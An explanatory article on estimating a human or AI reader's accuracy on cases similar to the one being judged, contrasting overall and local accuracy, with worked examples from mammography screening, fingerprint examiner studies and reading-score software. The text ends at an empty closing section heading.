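# Judging a reader's accuracy on cases like the one at hand

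## Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A reader is a person or an AI system that examines a case and gives a verdict on it. Examples include a radiologist who decides from a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) whether to call a woman back for more tests, a fingerprint examiner who declares a match, and a program that labels an essay as machine-written. People usually report a reader's accuracy as a single percentage, the share of correct verdicts over a large batch of past cases. That percentage is an average, and the case at hand may be very different from most of the cases in the batch.

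The alternative to using overall accuracy is to look up how the reader did on past cases that resemble the new one. This takes more work, because someone has to keep the past verdicts with the correct answers, decide which cases count as similar, check that there are enough of them, and count how many the reader got right. The method works the same way for people and machines, because it needs only the verdicts and correct answers, not access to how the reader reached those verdicts.

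### Scoring a reader

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 115,973 women at five breast screening services in Britain's National Health Service. For each woman, it compared the first human reader's decision with that of a mammography system from Google.

Researchers score either reader against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up. They counted a woman as having cancer if it was detected at the screening visit, at the next visit, or between the two. By that standard, 2,001 women had cancer and 113,972 did not. A reader's past verdicts on cases with a known reference standard make up that reader's record.

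A reference standard can contain mistakes. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method without error. The choice of standard can change the score substantially. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI system caught 54.1% of cancers under the 39-month standard, but 91.3% when they counted only the cancers found at the original screening visit. The narrower standard leaves out every cancer that the screening service missed at the time, so missing those cancers doesn't lower a reader's score.

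Five measures are commonly calculated from a reader's record. Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader cleared. A doctor or patient deciding whether to believe a verdict can instead use the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive verdicts that were right, or the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative verdicts that were right.

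The table gives all five. Sensitivity and specificity are the published rates. The other rows are calculated from those rates and the counts above, so they have small rounding errors. The last column is for a hypothetical reader who clears every woman without looking.

| Measure | First human reader | AI system | Clears everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 93.6% | 98.3% |
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% | 0% |
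| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.8% | 14.3% | no positive verdicts |
| Negative predictive value | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

The imaginary reader has much higher overall accuracy. More than 98% of the women were healthy, so overall accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. The AI system caught roughly 200 more cancers than the human reader but raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms. Overall accuracy puts the human ahead because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, which few patients would do.

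Both readers' positive verdicts were right about one time in seven. That figure depends heavily on how common cancer is among the women tested. If 10% of them had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give the AI system a positive predictive value of about 51%. Sensitivity and specificity also vary. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that the balance of errors differs across settings, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had. All five measures depend on the mix of cases as well as on the reader. Researchers who follow the STARD checklist therefore report where, when and how they found their patients. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since published a version for AI systems, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

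### Local accuracy

Local accuracy is the probability that the reader is correct on cases like the new one. Write x for the features that describe a case: for a mammogram, perhaps the density of the breast tissue, the make of the machine, and whether this is the woman's first screen. Then

a(x) = P(correct | case features x)

where the vertical bar means "given". Much of the machine-learning literature calls this quantity pointwise reliability. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, express it as the probability that the predicted class equals the true class for a single example. Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, use nearly the same definition, and add that accuracy and similar summary scores do not capture it.

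Overall accuracy and local accuracy are connected by simple arithmetic. If p(x) is the share of tested cases with features x, then

overall accuracy = sum over all x of p(x) × a(x)

Overall accuracy is the average of a(x) over the cases tested, with the hit rate for each kind of case weighted by how often that kind appeared in the test.

Suppose a reader has a record of 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 are typical, and the reader got 855 of them right (95%). The other 100 are atypical, meaning unlike most of the record, and the reader got 60 of them right (60%). Overall accuracy is 91.5%. If a new case is plainly atypical, the relevant figure is 60%. Anyone who uses the overall figure will expect an error in about one in twelve such cases, but the reader has been getting two in five wrong.

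Overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reader. If the same reader moved to a clinic where half the cases are atypical, overall accuracy there would be half of 95% plus half of 60%, or 77.5%, even though a(x) is the same for every x. More generally, if w is the share of atypical cases, this reader's overall accuracy is 95% minus 35w percentage points, so it can be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

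Overall accuracy alone is not enough to work out a reader's accuracy on one kind of case. Suppose a reader scored 91.5% on 1,000 cases, 100 of which were atypical. The reader might have got all 900 typical cases right and only 15 of the atypical ones, or all 100 atypical cases right and 815 of the typical ones. Accuracy on atypical cases could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 100%. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, make the general point that a predictive model can have a low average error but large errors on some types of input. Real readers' accuracy also varies between kinds of case, sometimes enough to change which of two readers is better.

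An atypical case is not necessarily a difficult one. An image can look unlike anything else in the record and still be easy to judge, and an ordinary-looking image can hide a tumour that nearly everyone misses. The reader in the example does worse on the atypical cases, but another reader might do better on them. The only way to find out is to count how often that reader is right on each kind of case.

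A single verdict is either right or wrong, so a 60% probability that it is right refers to the group of cases that share the features x. The true answer will vary among these cases, and a human reader may also judge the same image differently on different days. The figure therefore depends on how finely x describes the case. Suppose the 100 atypical cases consist of 50 with scars from earlier surgery, of which the reader got 40 right, and 50 with unusual anatomy, of which the reader got 20 right. The 60% is an average of 80% and 40%, and anyone who can tell scars from anatomy should use the figure for the matching group. But if x describes every pixel, no past case will match. Any usable estimate of local accuracy therefore needs a description detailed enough to separate groups like these but general enough to match past cases.

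The other four measures can also be calculated on similar cases alone, and in screening they are nearly essential. The imaginary reader who clears everyone would have a local accuracy near 98% on almost any group of healthy-looking mammograms. When one answer is rare, it makes sense to calculate local sensitivity and predictive values as well as local accuracy.

### Confidence and measured accuracy

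Readers often report how confident they are in a verdict. A radiologist may say that she is nearly certain, and most AI classifiers output a probability along with the verdict. This confidence concerns the case at hand, but it needs to be checked against outcomes before it is treated as local accuracy. Nicora and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that gives a patient a 0.89 probability of having a tumour and so returns a positive verdict. A separate assessment of the verdict's reliability might come out at 0.7. The lower number estimates how far to trust the verdict without assuming that the classifier's probability is right.

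The usual check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reader claims 90% confidence on 200 cases, about 180 of those verdicts should be right. Kelly and colleagues note that Google's mammography system was not perfectly calibrated to produce a probability of disease, although its calibration was acceptably similar across groups of women.

Good overall calibration is not enough, because calibration, like accuracy, can be an average over different kinds of cases. Suppose the reader with the 1,000 cases states 91.5% confidence every time. This reader is perfectly calibrated over the whole record, but overconfident by 31.5 points on the atypical cases and slightly underconfident on the typical ones.

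In two studies, human readers were less confident on harder cases, but their confidence fell proportionally less than their accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65% of easy cases correctly and 40% of difficult ones, while their mean confidence fell only from 6.34 to 5.41. Confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy on easy cases but not on difficult ones. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* shows a similar pattern, with mean confidence of 7.21 out of 10 on a case that about 70% of participants got right and 6.33 on a case that only about 35% got right.

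By contrast, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* reports that participants tended to be right when they felt more confident. Their high-confidence verdicts were correct 75.9% to 79.9% of the time, with little difference between groups with very different levels of experience. Confidence can therefore help predict accuracy, but how much it helps seems to depend on the task and the kind of case, which is a reason to measure the relationship each time.

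AI readers also need to be judged on cases like the one at hand. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) covers three families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. On pooled sets of medical questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy, and making the models larger did not help. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) is a pilot audit of six such models on brain MRI scans. The newest and most accurate model was also the most overconfident on the cases it got wrong.

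Unusual cases pose a further problem. Nicora and colleagues cite a large comparison of methods in which calibration got worse as the data moved away from the models' training data. A model's own probability is therefore least reliable in roughly the cases where a user would most want to rely on it.

### Are there similar cases, and was the reader right on them?

If neither overall accuracy nor confidence is enough, the remaining evidence is the record, which has to be checked in two ways. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) name both checks in *Tutorial*, a short guide to safe and reliable machine learning. The density principle is to check whether the new case is close to cases the model trained on, and the local fit principle is to check whether the model was accurate on the closest of those cases. Schulam and Saria trace both principles to work by Leonard and colleagues in 1992.

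Both principles refer to training cases, which suits a model but not a person, because nobody can list every image that shaped a radiologist's judgement. Even for a model, accuracy on training cases tends to overstate accuracy on new ones, because the model has already been fitted to them. It is better to apply both principles to a record of the reader's verdicts on cases that were new to the reader. Nicora and colleagues partly do this. They allow the nearest cases to come from a separate validation set, and they accept a prediction as reliable only if it passes both checks.

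A reader's record may show poor accuracy on similar cases, or it may contain no similar cases at all. In the running example, the record holds 100 cases similar to the atypical one, and the reader's accuracy on them is 60%. That result is poor but usable, because a doctor who knows it can ask for another opinion. Kelly and colleagues excluded women with breast implants from their study, so for a woman with implants, their record contains no similar case for either reader. The AI system's 93.6% does not apply to her mammogram, and no local figure can replace it until someone collects verdicts on images like hers.

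## When overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy gives the wrong answer for a single case when the reader's accuracy differs between kinds of case and the new case belongs to a kind that the reader handles better or worse than average. The size of the mistake follows from simple arithmetic. Let w be the share of the record that belongs to the same kind as the new case, a_k the reader's accuracy on that kind, and a_r the reader's accuracy on the rest of the record. Then

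overall accuracy − a_k = (1 − w) × (a_r − a_k)

If the reader is equally accurate on both, the right-hand side is zero, however rare the new case's kind is. If accuracy differs, the mistake is largest for rare kinds. Overall accuracy is off by 98% of the difference for a kind that makes up 2% of the record, but by only 20% of the difference for a kind that makes up 80%.

A local estimate is worth the work when a mistake of that size would change what someone does. Because a_k is unknown at the outset, the decision has to rely first on published evidence of how much similar readers vary, and then on a statistical test of the record.

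### Atypical cases and difficult cases

The formula keeps rarity (w) separate from difficulty (a_r − a_k), and breast density shows why that matters. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Payne, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, measured this effect in 49,948 screening visits at a British site. Two people read each mammogram, with arbitration when needed, so the "reader" here is a team. Software sorted the mammograms into four density categories, from a (almost entirely fat) to d (extremely dense). The reading team found 66.6% of the cancers that came to light at screening or within 40 months of a clear result.

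The table sorts the four categories by how common they are and how well the team read them. The dividing lines are a quarter of all visits and the overall sensitivity of 66.6%.

| | Easier than average | Harder than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Scattered dense tissue (b): 46.4% of visits, sensitivity 73.5% | Unevenly dense tissue (c): 26.6% of visits, sensitivity 59.8% |
| Less common | Almost entirely fat (a): 17.3% of visits, sensitivity 75.0% | Extremely dense tissue (d): 9.7% of visits, sensitivity 51.3% |

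A search for unusual cases would overlook category c because more than a quarter of the women are in it, yet the team missed two in five of their cancers. Category a is less common than b or c, but the team read it at least as well as any other. Category d is both uncommon and hard to read, and the overall sensitivity is about 15 points too high for it. The 51.3% sensitivity for category d is also a rough estimate. Even with almost 50,000 visits, only 78 women in that category had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 40.2% to 62.4%.

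The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of group. In Payne and colleagues' counts, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 97.4% in category a to 94.8% in category d, so density would hardly seem to matter if we looked only at local accuracy.

### How much human readers vary

Sensitivity also fell with breast density in Dutch screening. Wanders, Holland and colleagues (2016), in *Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography*, analysed 111,898 examinations, each read by two radiologists, and found sensitivities of 85.7%, 77.6%, 69.5% and 61.0% from the least to the most dense category. These figures are higher than the British ones, but Wanders and colleagues counted missed cancers for only 24 months, and half of the missed cancers in Britain appeared after that. In both countries, sensitivity was about 24 points lower in the most dense category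 than in the least dense.

Sensitivity also varies with age among women in the same density category. Within category c, Payne and colleagues found a sensitivity of 70.8% in women over 60 and 51.8% in women aged 60 or under. A figure for "women with density c" is therefore an average over groups that differ by 19 percentage points.

A difference between groups of cases can also look small when stated as accuracy and large when stated as error rates. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, checked hospital radiology reports on brain MRI scans from 3,623 stroke patients. They classed 932 of the strokes as challenging because the damaged area was either very small, or small and scanned within three hours of the first symptoms. The reports missed 38 of these (4.1%) and 16 of the other 2,691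 (0.6%). Sensitivity was above 95% in both groups, but a challenging stroke was about seven times as likely to be missed. The true miss rates may be higher, since the experts who set the reference standard had read the radiology reports.

In the FBI's 2011 Black Box study, 169 fingerprint examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. For each pair, they had to decide whether a mark like those found at crime scenes came from the same source as a clean reference print. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) reproduces the counts. Examiners declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They ruled out a match in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same source, a false negative rate of 7.5%.

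Both rates depend on how one treats inconclusive verdicts, which are included in the denominator but never counted as errors. Excluding them gives a false positive rate of 0.17% and a false negative rate of 10.9%.

These rates average over examiners and over pairs of prints, and either could be the source of the errors. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, separated the two with the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. It gives each examiner i a proficiency θ_i and each pair of prints j a difficulty b_j, and sets

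P(examiner i is correct on pair j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − b_j)))

When an examiner's proficiency equals a pair's difficulty, the examiner has a 50% chance of being right. An examiner whose proficiency is 3 units above the difficulty has a 95% chance. If the next pair is 2 units harder, the same examiner's chance drops to 73%. The model estimates all the proficiencies and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong verdicts, which is possible because many examiners judged each pair.

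Luby and colleagues found that estimated proficiency varied substantially among examiners who had got between 94% and 96% of their conclusive verdicts right, because some had received harder pairs of prints than others. In a second model, which followed each decision step by step, the pairs differed from one another more than the examiners did. Luby and colleagues take this to suggest that many responses depend more on the pair than on the examiner's habits.

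This also explains why a perfect score can mean very little. In a typical proficiency test for fingerprint examiners, 300 to 500 people judge eleven or twelve items, and most of them get every item right. The items are mostly easy, so the results usually can't separate experts from non-experts. A perfect score on such a test is almost no evidence of how well an examiner would do on a smudged partial print.

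The Rasch model has limits as a way to estimate local accuracy. Luby and colleagues treated inconclusive verdicts as if they were missing at random, although examiners presumably give that verdict more often on hard pairs. The model also ranks the pairs in one order of difficulty for everyone, so it cannot represent an examiner who is good in general but poor on one type of print. And it estimates difficulty from other examiners' verdicts, which do not exist for a new print. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* addresses that last problem by predicting difficulty from measurements of the image.

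Examiners' own ratings of a pair's difficulty are a weaker substitute. Luby and colleagues found that some examiners consistently rated pairs as harder than others did, and that this had no apparent relation to proficiency. They also found that examiners tended to understate the difficulty of the hardest pairs.

Some variation remains even when the case is identical. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs they had each judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the verdicts that changed became inconclusive.

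### How much AI readers vary

In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named a problem in medical AI "hidden stratification". A model can do well on a labelled category, such as "cancer", while failing on an unlabelled subgroup within it. The test results then look good, and the failure goes unseen until someone separates out the cases in that subgroup.

Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested a system from Lunit on 163,449 screening exams from Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta. Several of the co-authors are Lunit employees. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without cancer. The AUC was 0.91 overall and did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or age, but it was 0.85 for non-invasive cancers and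 0.80 for exams with calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can be a sign of cancer.

Whether calcifications are rare depends on the denominator. They appeared in only 3.7% of the exams but in 46% of the cancers found at screening. They can be treated as a small subgroup when the question is how often the system raises a false alarm, but not when it is how often the system misses cancer, because for sensitivity the w in the formula is the share of cancers.

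The same system's overall sensitivity was 86% in the validation figures reported by the US Food and Drug Administration and 73% at Emory. Different mixes of cases may explain some of that gap, although the studies could differ in other ways. The Emory figure leaves out the 105 cancers that appeared within a year of a clear screen. The system had flagged 33 of them.

AI systems differ in which cases they find difficult. *A Density-Informed Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Improving Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that a mammography model had a sensitivity of 96.3% in fatty breasts (26 of 27 cancers) and 67.9% in dense ones (19 of 28), though the sample was small. By contrast, the Lunit system's AUC in dense breasts was 0.90, almost the same as its overall AUC.

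Part of that contrast may arise because AUC depends on how a system ranks cases, while sensitivity depends on the score at which it flags a case. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found lower sensitivity in denser breasts but, in the same dataset, a higher AUC in the densest category than in the second least dense.

That study also contains an example of hidden stratification. On the Emory data, its model had a sensitivity of 62% for African American or Black women with the least dense breasts. This could not be seen in the figure for African American or Black women as a whole. Nor would anyone expect it from human readers, who do best on the least dense breasts. A well-documented weakness in people is a reason to test an AI system on the same cases, but the system may also have quite different weaknesses.

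Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, compared the AI system Transpara with radiologists on 15,356 women in Germany. Transpara caught 102 of 115 cancers, and the average radiologist caught 87. Of the 14 lobular cancers, which begin in the milk-producing glands, Transpara caught 13 and the average radiologist caught 7. But of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, Transpara caught 8 and the average radiologist caught 10.

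Such results are useful for improving a system but hard to apply to a new case, because nobody knows that a cancer is lobular or non-invasive until after a biopsy, and by then the reader's verdict no longer matters. A local estimate can use only features available when the reader gives the verdict, such as density, age or visible calcifications.

### Testing whether one figure is enough

Sometimes a reader's accuracy hardly varies between cases, and then a local estimate only adds noise. Yang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference for Error-Prone Count Data*, found this for human raters but not for AI speech-recognition software scoring the same material. Their data came from a test in which schoolchildren read a short passage aloud and a scorer counts the words read correctly. Between 42 and 51 children read each of ten passages, which were 44 to 69 words long. One human rater scored each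 child under simulated classroom conditions, and the software scored the same reading. A consensus of several raters served as the reference standard.

The human score exactly matched the consensus for 64.3% of the children, and the software's score for 42.2%. Yang and colleagues described each scorer by two rates: the chance of giving credit for a word read correctly, and the chance of marking a misread word as wrong. They then fitted two models to each scorer, one with the same two rates for all ten passages and one with separate rates for each passage.

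A model with more rates always fits the data at least as well, even when the extra rates describe only chance. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates that the model estimates, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed scores under the fitted model. A better fit lowers the second part, and each additional rate adds 2. The model with the lower total is preferable. The table gives the published AIC values and the fit calculated from them.

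| Scorer | Model | k | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One common accuracy | 2 | 845.2 | 849.2 |
| Human | Separate accuracy for each passage | 20 | 826.7 | 866.7 |
| AI | One common accuracy | 2 | 1,919.1 | 1,923.1 |
| AI | Separate accuracy for each passage | 20 | 1,790.5 | 1,830.5 |

For the human raters, 18 extra rates improved the fit by 18.5, close to the average improvement of about 18 that 18 useless rates would produce by chance. For the software, the improvement was 128.6, far more than the penalty of 36. The BIC, a similar criterion that penalizes each rate more heavily, led to the same two choices.

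The human raters' estimated chance of catching a misread word ranged from 58% on one passage to 78% on another, but children misread few words, so these estimates are too imprecise to show that the raters' accuracy really differed between passages. The software's estimated chance of crediting a correctly read word ranged only from 95.1% to 98.5%, but those estimates are more precise because they rest on thousands of words. The share of correctly read words it failed to credit was about three times as high on the worst passage as on the best.

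The software result calls for caution because each child read only one passage, so a few poor recordings could make a passage look hard. The model also treats a scorer's errors on different words as independent. If background noise makes the software miss many words from the same child, the errors will cluster, and the AIC will overstate the evidence for differences between passages. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the variation reflects the passages or isolated anomalies.

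The same comparison works for any record of right and wrong verdicts. You can divide the cases into kinds, using features that were available when the verdict was given. If the reader got c out of n cases right in one kind, that kind contributes c × ln(c/n) + (n − c) × ln(1 − c/n) to ln L. Adding up the contributions gives ln L for the separate-rates model, and applying the formula once to the whole record gives ln L for the single-rate model. You can then calculate both AICs.

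For the cancers in the study by Payne and colleagues, a model with a single sensitivity has an AIC of 784.1, and a model with a separate sensitivity for each density category has an AIC of 770.1. The second model's AIC is lower even with the penalty for its three extra parameters. The BIC is almost the same for both, at 788.5 for the first model and 787.7 for the second. The British data alone leave some doubt, but the Dutch data show the same decline in sensitivity, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

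### Searching many subgroups

The AIC comparison is fair if the analyst chose the division in advance, but not if the analyst tried many divisions and kept the best. Suppose a reader is equally accurate on all cases, and an analyst splits a large record in two by an irrelevant feature, such as the day of the week. The AIC will still be lower for separate rates about 16% of the time. If the analyst tries ten such features, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 82%.

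In the German study, Lehnen and colleagues compared the AI system with the average radiologist on seven types of cancer and on all cancers together. They state that these analyses were exploratory and not corrected for multiple testing. A simple correction for seven comparisons lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The AI system's advantage on slow-growing, hormone-sensitive cancers (p = 0.004) meets this threshold, but its advantage on lobular cancers (p = 0.016) does not. Its apparent disadvantage on triple-negative cancers amounts to a difference of two tumours, with a confidence interval from a 47-point deficit to a 14-point advantage.

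The remedy is to choose a few kinds of case before looking at the verdicts, each with a reason to expect a difference in accuracy, and to confirm any surprising difference on new cases. Breast density easily meets this standard because its effect has a physical explanation and studies in two countries agree on it. But finding no significant difference in a small subgroup doesn't show that the reader is as accurate there. With twelve cancers, even a large difference would usually go undetected.

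### When overall accuracy is the right figure

Overall accuracy is the right figure for choosing one reader to handle a whole stream of cases, if the mix of cases stays the same and all errors are equally serious. The expected number of errors is then the number of cases multiplied by the overall error rate, and it doesn't matter which kinds of case they occur in.

A school that uses all ten reading passages equally often is in this position. Of every 10,000 words children read correctly, the software would fail to credit about 250 and a human rater about 24. The school can compare those two numbers, along with the cost of each scorer, without knowing which passages cause the errors. If it later used only the passage the software handles worst, the software's figure would rise to about 490, and the old average would no longer apply.

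Overall accuracy is also the best figure to use when nobody knows anything that distinguishes the case. Before a woman's first mammogram, her breast density is usually unknown, so the screening service can only quote its average sensitivity for women her age. Once the image is taken, software can measure her density during the same visit, and the sensitivity for her density category replaces the average.

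## Recording past decisions and defining similarity

Mistakes in the record, or in the rule for deciding which cases are similar, can greatly change an estimate of local accuracy, and they usually aren't visible from the final percentage.

### What each entry should hold

The table shows an invented entry for a mammography AI. An entry for a radiologist would have the same rows except the last.

| Item | Example |
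|---|---|
| Case | Woman 4127, left breast, age 52, density c, first screen, make of machine, image file |
| Verdict | Recall, score 47 out of 100, suspicious area in the upper outer part of the breast |
| Reference standard | Cancer at that spot, confirmed by biopsy |
| Dates | Verdict 3 March 2025, biopsy 20 March 2025 |
| Reading conditions | Routine screening, no earlier mammograms available, no other reader's opinion shown |
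| Version and settings | Version 2.1, recall at a score of 10 or more |

The reader has to give the verdict without knowing the answer. If a radiologist sees the answers after a test and later retakes it, her second score partly measures her memory of the answers.

The verdict should include the location of the finding, because a reader can correctly recall a woman with cancer after marking the wrong area. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast with a 17 mm tumour to which Lunit's AI system gave a score of 7, below the recall threshold of 10. The system gave a score of 15 to a different area, behind the nipple, which few if any human readers had marked. Scoring by breast counts this as a correct recall, while scoring by tumour counts it as a missed cancer. Across all the test cases,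 scoring by tumour instead of by breast lowered the average human reader's sensitivity from 87.5% to 83.2%, and the AI system's from 88.7% to 87.5%.

Each entry should also include how the correct answer was established, since the method often differs between positive and negative cases. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, biopsies confirmed the cancers, while at least two expert radiologists and a clear mammogram two to four years later confirmed the healthy cases. That study also used separate test sets with and without earlier mammograms, a difference in reading conditions that an entry should include.

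Reading conditions can change individual verdicts without changing average agreement. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed data in which pathologists marked cell nuclei on the same breast-cancer slides twice, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. Olayinka compared both sets of responses with the output of a different AI system. Agreement was 54.7% both times, but 19.6% of paired responses switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Some would have switched anyway, because people don't always repeat their own verdicts. Still, a verdict given with AI help is poor evidence of what the same person would have decided alone on that case.

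An AI reader's accuracy depends on its recall threshold, so the threshold counts as part of the reader. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, lists results for Lunit's system at three thresholds on the same mammograms. At the developer's recommended threshold, sensitivity was 84% and specificity 89%. At a lower threshold that matched the average human reader's specificity, sensitivity was 91%. At another that matched the average human reader's sensitivity, specificity was 77%. If the record keeps the raw score, someone can work out what the verdict would have been at any threshold. This helps when the threshold has to change. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, the threshold needed recalibrating because the data had shifted from the earlier study.

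### Training cases and model updates

The cases used to train an AI system don't belong in its record, because its accuracy on them can overstate its accuracy on new cases. For example, a program that labels each image by copying the label of the most similar training image would score 100% on its training images, because each image's closest match is itself. It would do so even if the labels had come from coin tosses, though it would then score about 50% on new images. Other models memorize less completely, so the gap between their scores on training images and new ones is usually smaller.

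A few training cases in a large record barely affect overall accuracy, but they can badly distort local accuracy if they are the nearest neighbours of the new case. Other images of the same patients cause the same problem, but less severely. Taib and colleagues avoided the problem by using mammograms that Lunit had no access to while developing the system, before or after the study.

An update to the model can make a record obsolete even when the summary figures barely change. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the AI system Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening exams. Version 2.1 had a different architecture and more training data. Of the 200 interval cancers in the study (cancers diagnosed between screening rounds), the old version gave 90 the top score on its 1-to-10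 scale, and the new version gave 89 the top score.

The new version raised 23 of the 200 interval cancers to the top score of 10 and lowered 24 others from it, so the result changed for 47. If a screening service treated a score of 10 as a recall, almost a quarter of the old entries for interval cancers would be wrong for the new version. The result also changed for 69 of the 737 cancers found at screening, and 58 of those changes were improvements.

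If the service has kept its images, it can rebuild the record by running the new version on all of them, provided the developer hasn't since used them for training. Nobody can rebuild a radiologist's record this way. Her skill also changes with experience, and no version number marks the change, but the dates in the record make it possible to rely on her recent verdicts.

### How a record becomes biased

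The most common problem is that people check only some verdicts against the correct answer. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran an AI system silently alongside the usual two human readers for eight months at a British screening service. They reviewed the cases flagged by the AI, the humans or both, so they couldn't count cancers that both the AI and the humans missed.

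Checking only the cases a reader recalls can greatly raise or lower the reader's score. Suppose that, of 1,000 women, a reader recalls 100, including 10 with cancer, and clears 900, including 5 with cancer. If only the recalled women get a biopsy, the record contains 10 cancers, all of them caught, so sensitivity looks like 100% when it is really 67%. Accuracy on the biopsied cases is just 10%, although the reader was right about 905 of the 1,000 women.

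The German study by Lehnen and colleagues reports a sensitivity of 100%, or 115 out of 115 cancers, for the combination of two radiologists and Transpara. But those 115 consist of 105 cancers found by the two radiologists and 10 found only by the software, so the combination's sensitivity had to be 100%. Comparisons between the individual readers are still informative, because each missed some cancers that another found.

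The best remedy is to follow up everyone, as Kelly and colleagues did for 39 months. It takes less work to check a random sample of the cleared cases and weight them by how many cases each one represents. If someone checks one in ten, each counts ten times in the calculation.

Readers can also leave cases unanswered. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, reviewed studies in which examiners compare fingerprints, bullets or other evidence and researchers record only their conclusions. In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, about a third of the people who agreed to take part never responded to any comparison. In a later study of palm prints, only 185 of the 328 enrolled examiners gave any verdict on prints from different sources, and those 185 gave verdicts on 2,560 of the 4,070 such comparisons assigned to them.

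If examiners skip comparisons for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, the measured error rate becomes less precise but not biased. If they tend to skip the ones they would get wrong, it will be too low. Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in the palm-print data. Examiners employed outside the United States had made half of the false matches, though they were 18% of the active participants. They made up about 19% of the examiners whose details were available, but 29% of those who skipped more than half of their comparisons (14 of 49). A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories were also more likely to skip, but two other groups with higher error rates were not. This is modest evidence that skipping is related to errors.

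Khan and Carriquiry then simulated how much this could matter, using a study of bullet comparisons with a reported false positive rate of 0.7%. They created 173 imaginary examiners with 20 comparisons each and left about 18% of the verdicts missing. When the examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong, the recorded error rate was again 0.7%, but the rate over all comparisons was 3.6%. Khan and Carriquiry present this as an illustration. Data released later do not fit it, because every false match in the real study came from an examiner who had answered all the assigned comparisons. But the simulation shows that readers could not rule out a rate five times as high from the published summary alone.

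A blank response should stay blank in the record. In Olayinka's data, 607 of 11,440 possible responses were blank because a pathologist had not worked on that part of the slide. Olayinka treated these as missing rather than as verdicts that no nucleus was there. An inconclusive verdict also needs its own label, so that users of the record can decide how to count it. Khan and Carriquiry note that forensic studies almost always count inconclusive verdicts as correct.

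Finally, the readers may be unrepresentative. Khan and Carriquiry found that the black-box studies they examined all relied on volunteers, and some added entry requirements. Among other requirements, examiners in the bullet study had to belong to a professional association and work for an accredited public laboratory. Of 60 firearms experts whose CVs Khan and Carriquiry found in court materials, only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. Those 60 are not a representative sample either, but they do give evidence in court, and most of them would not have qualified for the study.

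This matters when someone judges an examiner by the record of a group she wasn't in. If she has a good record of her own, the concern is instead whether she or her employer chose which of her cases went into it.

### Related items are not independent cases

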